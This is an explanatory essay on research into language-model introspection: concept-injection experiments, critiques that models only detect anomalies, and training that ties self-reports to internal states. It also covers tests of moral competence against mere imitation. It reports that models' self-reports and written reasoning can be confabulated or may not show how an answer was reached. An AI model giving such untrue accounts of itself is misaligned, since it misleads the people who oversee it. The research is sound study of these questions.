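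These reports can't have come from general human opinion about fridges. They may still have come from information stored during training about each imaginary person's preferences, rather than from observing the choice being made. Similarly, a woman who says she cares more about a flat's light than its price may be recalling a fact about herself.

### Planting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first published in October 2025, used a more direct method. While a network processes text, each layer passes on a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when a Claude model received "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations when it received the same request about other words. The difference stands roughly for the concept of dust. He then added it to the model's activations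 during an unrelated conversation:

new activations = old activations + strength × (activations for "dust" − average for other words)

Suppose there were three numbers instead of thousands, "dust" gave (1, 3, 1), and the average was (1, 0, 2). The difference would be (0, 3, −1), so at a strength of 2 he would add (0, 6, −2).

The model had read that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, and had to say whether it detected one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model replied coherently, said it detected a thought and named the right concept. It also had to report the detection before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could infer the injection from its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials with nothing injected, it never claimed to detect anything.

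The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. If it claims detection in at least 20% of trials with an injection, then by Bayes' rule a claim should multiply an observer's odds that there was an injection by about 7 or more. An observer who began with even odds would then be at least 87% sure. The model's claims of detection are therefore good evidence about its internal state, even though it learned its words from people. Its denials are much weaker evidence, because it misses most injections.

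Even when part of a model's self-report depends on its internal state, the model may invent the rest, borrowing descriptions from human writing. When Lindsey injected a representation of the concept "poetry" into a model's activations, the model said it sensed "a gentle intrusion or a whisper". He could check that it had named the right concept, but not that anything in it was like a whisper.

In another experiment, Lindsey made the model appear to have said "bread" where the word didn't fit, then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activations, it was more likely to say it had meant the word. The visible text was the same either way, so the answer depended partly on what had happened inside the model.

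Lindsey also has some evidence about where the ability comes from. Models trained only to predict the next word gave many false alarms, and none did better than chance overall. Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise find, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that later training does the most to bring out the ability. Since later training can include both imitation and reward, this comparison doesn't show which of them matters. Later training may also reveal an existing ability more than create a new one.

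### What the models detect

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open-weight models, Qwen and Llama. They again found no false alarms when nothing was injected. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases. If the model could tell what the concept was, its mistakes would probably be related to the right answer, as when someone trying to think of "violin" says "cello".

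Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened, but not what it is. Injections also made the models agree with some strange claims. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it has some ability to introspect.

Their result resembles a finding about people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings, tended to pick the pair on the far right, and gave reasons unrelated to its position. People, too, can report a preference and then make up a plausible explanation for it. Many people would therefore fail a test that required every detail of a self-report to depend on the state it describes.

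Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect injections at all. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on the same trials. Singh's team separated them by adding trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain word. Two models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often called these trials injections. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, they couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. So a model's claim that it detected an injection may multiply the odds of an injection by 7 when the alternative is an ordinary conversation, but by not much more than 1 when the alternative is a strange prompt.

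The researchers couldn't run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, which may do better. In one of his experiments, models could accurately copy out a sentence and also name an unrelated concept that he had injected while they read it. This suggests that they can, to some extent, distinguish an injected concept from text, but not that they can say how the concept got there. People can't always say where a thought came from either. Someone may know she has a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it in a shop or it just came to her.

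Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing what caused them. Their deeper objection is that accurate reports can't show that a system is monitoring itself. An engineer could write a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers get too large. The rule would be accurate and would depend on an internal state, but it would no more examine itself than a smoke alarm does. Lindsey had also required the model to represent the fact that it is having a certain thought, and he admits that he has only indirect evidence of this.

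The same team found a simpler flaw in an earlier test by Ji-An and colleagues (2025). That test sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they caused and asked models to predict each sentence's group. A small program given only the words, before the network had processed them, did as well as the models. When Singh's team changed the groups so that a sentence's meaning no longer revealed its group, the models scored little better than they would have by always choosing the larger group.

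Later work examines the mechanism. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that the detection effect survives when researchers remove the injection before asking about it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that influence whether a model reports an intervention and where in the text the model locates it. These findings make it less likely that the reports are unconnected to the model's internal state. But a smoke alarm also has components that make it go off, so finding such components doesn't establish that the model introspects.

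*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports the experiment most relevant to imitation. Models given ordinary training on correct self-reports learned to give the right reports without relying on the state they were reporting. When the training also altered that state, the reports came to depend on it. The card game with the jack suggests why. If a certain prompt always occurs with a certain internal state, a model can match the examples either by reporting the state or by reporting what usually goes with the prompt. Altering the state while leaving the prompt alone makes the second method give wrong reports.

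This is good evidence that the details of imitation training affect how far a self-report can be trusted. It also suggests that training on the human self-reports in ordinary text would be a poor way to teach introspection, because those reports describe the writers' states and not the network's. According to Singh and colleagues, Rivera and Africa (2026) used special training to produce a model that detects injections 95.5% of the time with no false alarms. Singh's team set such results aside, because training may install a mechanism for one task instead of revealing a general capacity. That possibility is a good reason to doubt that the model can report on much else, but not to deny that it detects injections.

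### The facsimile problem

An experimenter who has planted "dust" knows the right answer, but nobody can plant the right answer to a moral question, and people often disagree about what it is. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues describe one of the resulting difficulties as the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. They add that a single answer key is not enough, because moral decisions depend on many considerations that vary with context and people around the world hold different moral views.

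The paper proposes adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation by making it fail, and confirmatory tests, which look for positive signs of competence. The Stanford lecture notes *Moral evaluations*, which discuss the paper, compare adversarial cases to two chess positions that look alike but call for different play because one pawn has moved. To take a moral example, most people say that Ana may not read her sister's diary, and a model that has learned what most people say will agree. But the answer changes if the sister has been missing for two days and the police want to know where she might have gone. An irrelevant detail, such as the diary being green, should not change it.

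A case can also look like a familiar wrong without being one. For example, a father carries his screaming daughter out of a playground and puts her in his car because it is past her bedtime. A model that relied on the resemblance would call this an abduction, much as earlier models gave the stock answer to the altered surgeon riddle.

Tests like these examine how a capacity works now. A pupil who learned morality by copying out maxims would pass if he now sees which details matter, while someone with decades of hard experience could fail if he had stopped paying attention. Most of what Hills requires for moral understanding can also be tested this way, since it involves explaining a verdict and applying the reasons for it to new cases. Each test case is useful only while it is new, because once people have published it and argued about it online, a later model may have the answer from its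 training text.

The reason for running such tests doesn't depend on how a model was trained either. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's co-authors works, Haas and colleagues are thinking of decisions such as who should receive an organ transplant. They think moral competence would be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". A hospital wants to know what the model will do with a patient unlike any in its training text. The model's training is useful evidence about that, but good training wouldn't make up for bad decisions.

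A student quoted in the Stanford notes asks whether people could prove their competence by the same standard. They couldn't if the standard is never to be misled by a superficial resemblance, since many people answer the question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark without noticing that it should say Noah. It is fairer to give people and models the same unfamiliar cases and compare the results.

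### Asking for more than a verdict

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that many existing tests mainly check whether a model's verdicts agree with people's. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of this research, describes several tests adapted from questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. These questionnaires rely on people's answers usually reflecting how they think about moral matters, but a model might have learned the answers without the way of thinking. The overview also finds that researchers define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about the same technology.

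In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested whether a model could pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why they matter, reach a coherent judgement and recognise when it needed more information. They gave the same tasks to six language models, ordinary people and professional philosophers.

The models generally did better than the ordinary people on the short stories that researchers usually use. Those stories contain few irrelevant details, so the models had little need to work out which facts mattered. When Kilov's team wrote new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several of the models did significantly worse than people.

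A man asks a model for help planning a house move. He lists the removal firms' prices, the size of the van and the colour of the new curtains, and mentions in passing that he hasn't told his mother she is moving too. The model might say nothing about this because he didn't ask, even if it could write an excellent essay on whether it is wrong to move an elderly parent without her consent.

This is the most useful of these tests for separating a copied verdict from moral judgement, and people did comparatively well on it. But a failure may have little to do with morality, since long, cluttered descriptions can also make a reader miss a train time or a price. To show that a model specifically lacks moral sensitivity, researchers would need to check that it can find equally well-hidden non-moral facts. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

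The first experiment also suggests that tidy stories mostly test how well someone writes about moral problems. The models did better on these stories than ordinary people, many of whom did badly. But it isn't believable that the models had more moral understanding than ordinary people, or that the people who did badly were merely imitating it.

Cosmos Institute's more optimistic essay, *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, claims that the best systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites readers to try them on their own dilemmas. This is a useful test because a reader's private dilemma is unlikely to be in the training text, and the reader can keep asking follow-up questions. But readers will usually tell the model that they face a dilemma and make the important facts obvious, whereas Kilov's harder cases left the model to work these out.

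*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) evaluates the reasoning that models write out as well as their verdicts. This can catch a model that reaches an acceptable verdict for a bad reason. But a model could also have learned from human text which reasons people usually give, and this evaluation alone can't detect that. The written steps also may not show how the model reached its answer.

The experiments on self-reports suggest a way to check. A researcher could find the internal pattern that represents a morally important fact, such as that the owner of the diary has agreed, and alter it while leaving the story unchanged. If the model's verdict changed and its stated reason changed to match, the reason probably played some part in the verdict. If the verdict changed but the model still gave the old reason, its explanation would be much like the ones Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave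 for their choice of stockings.
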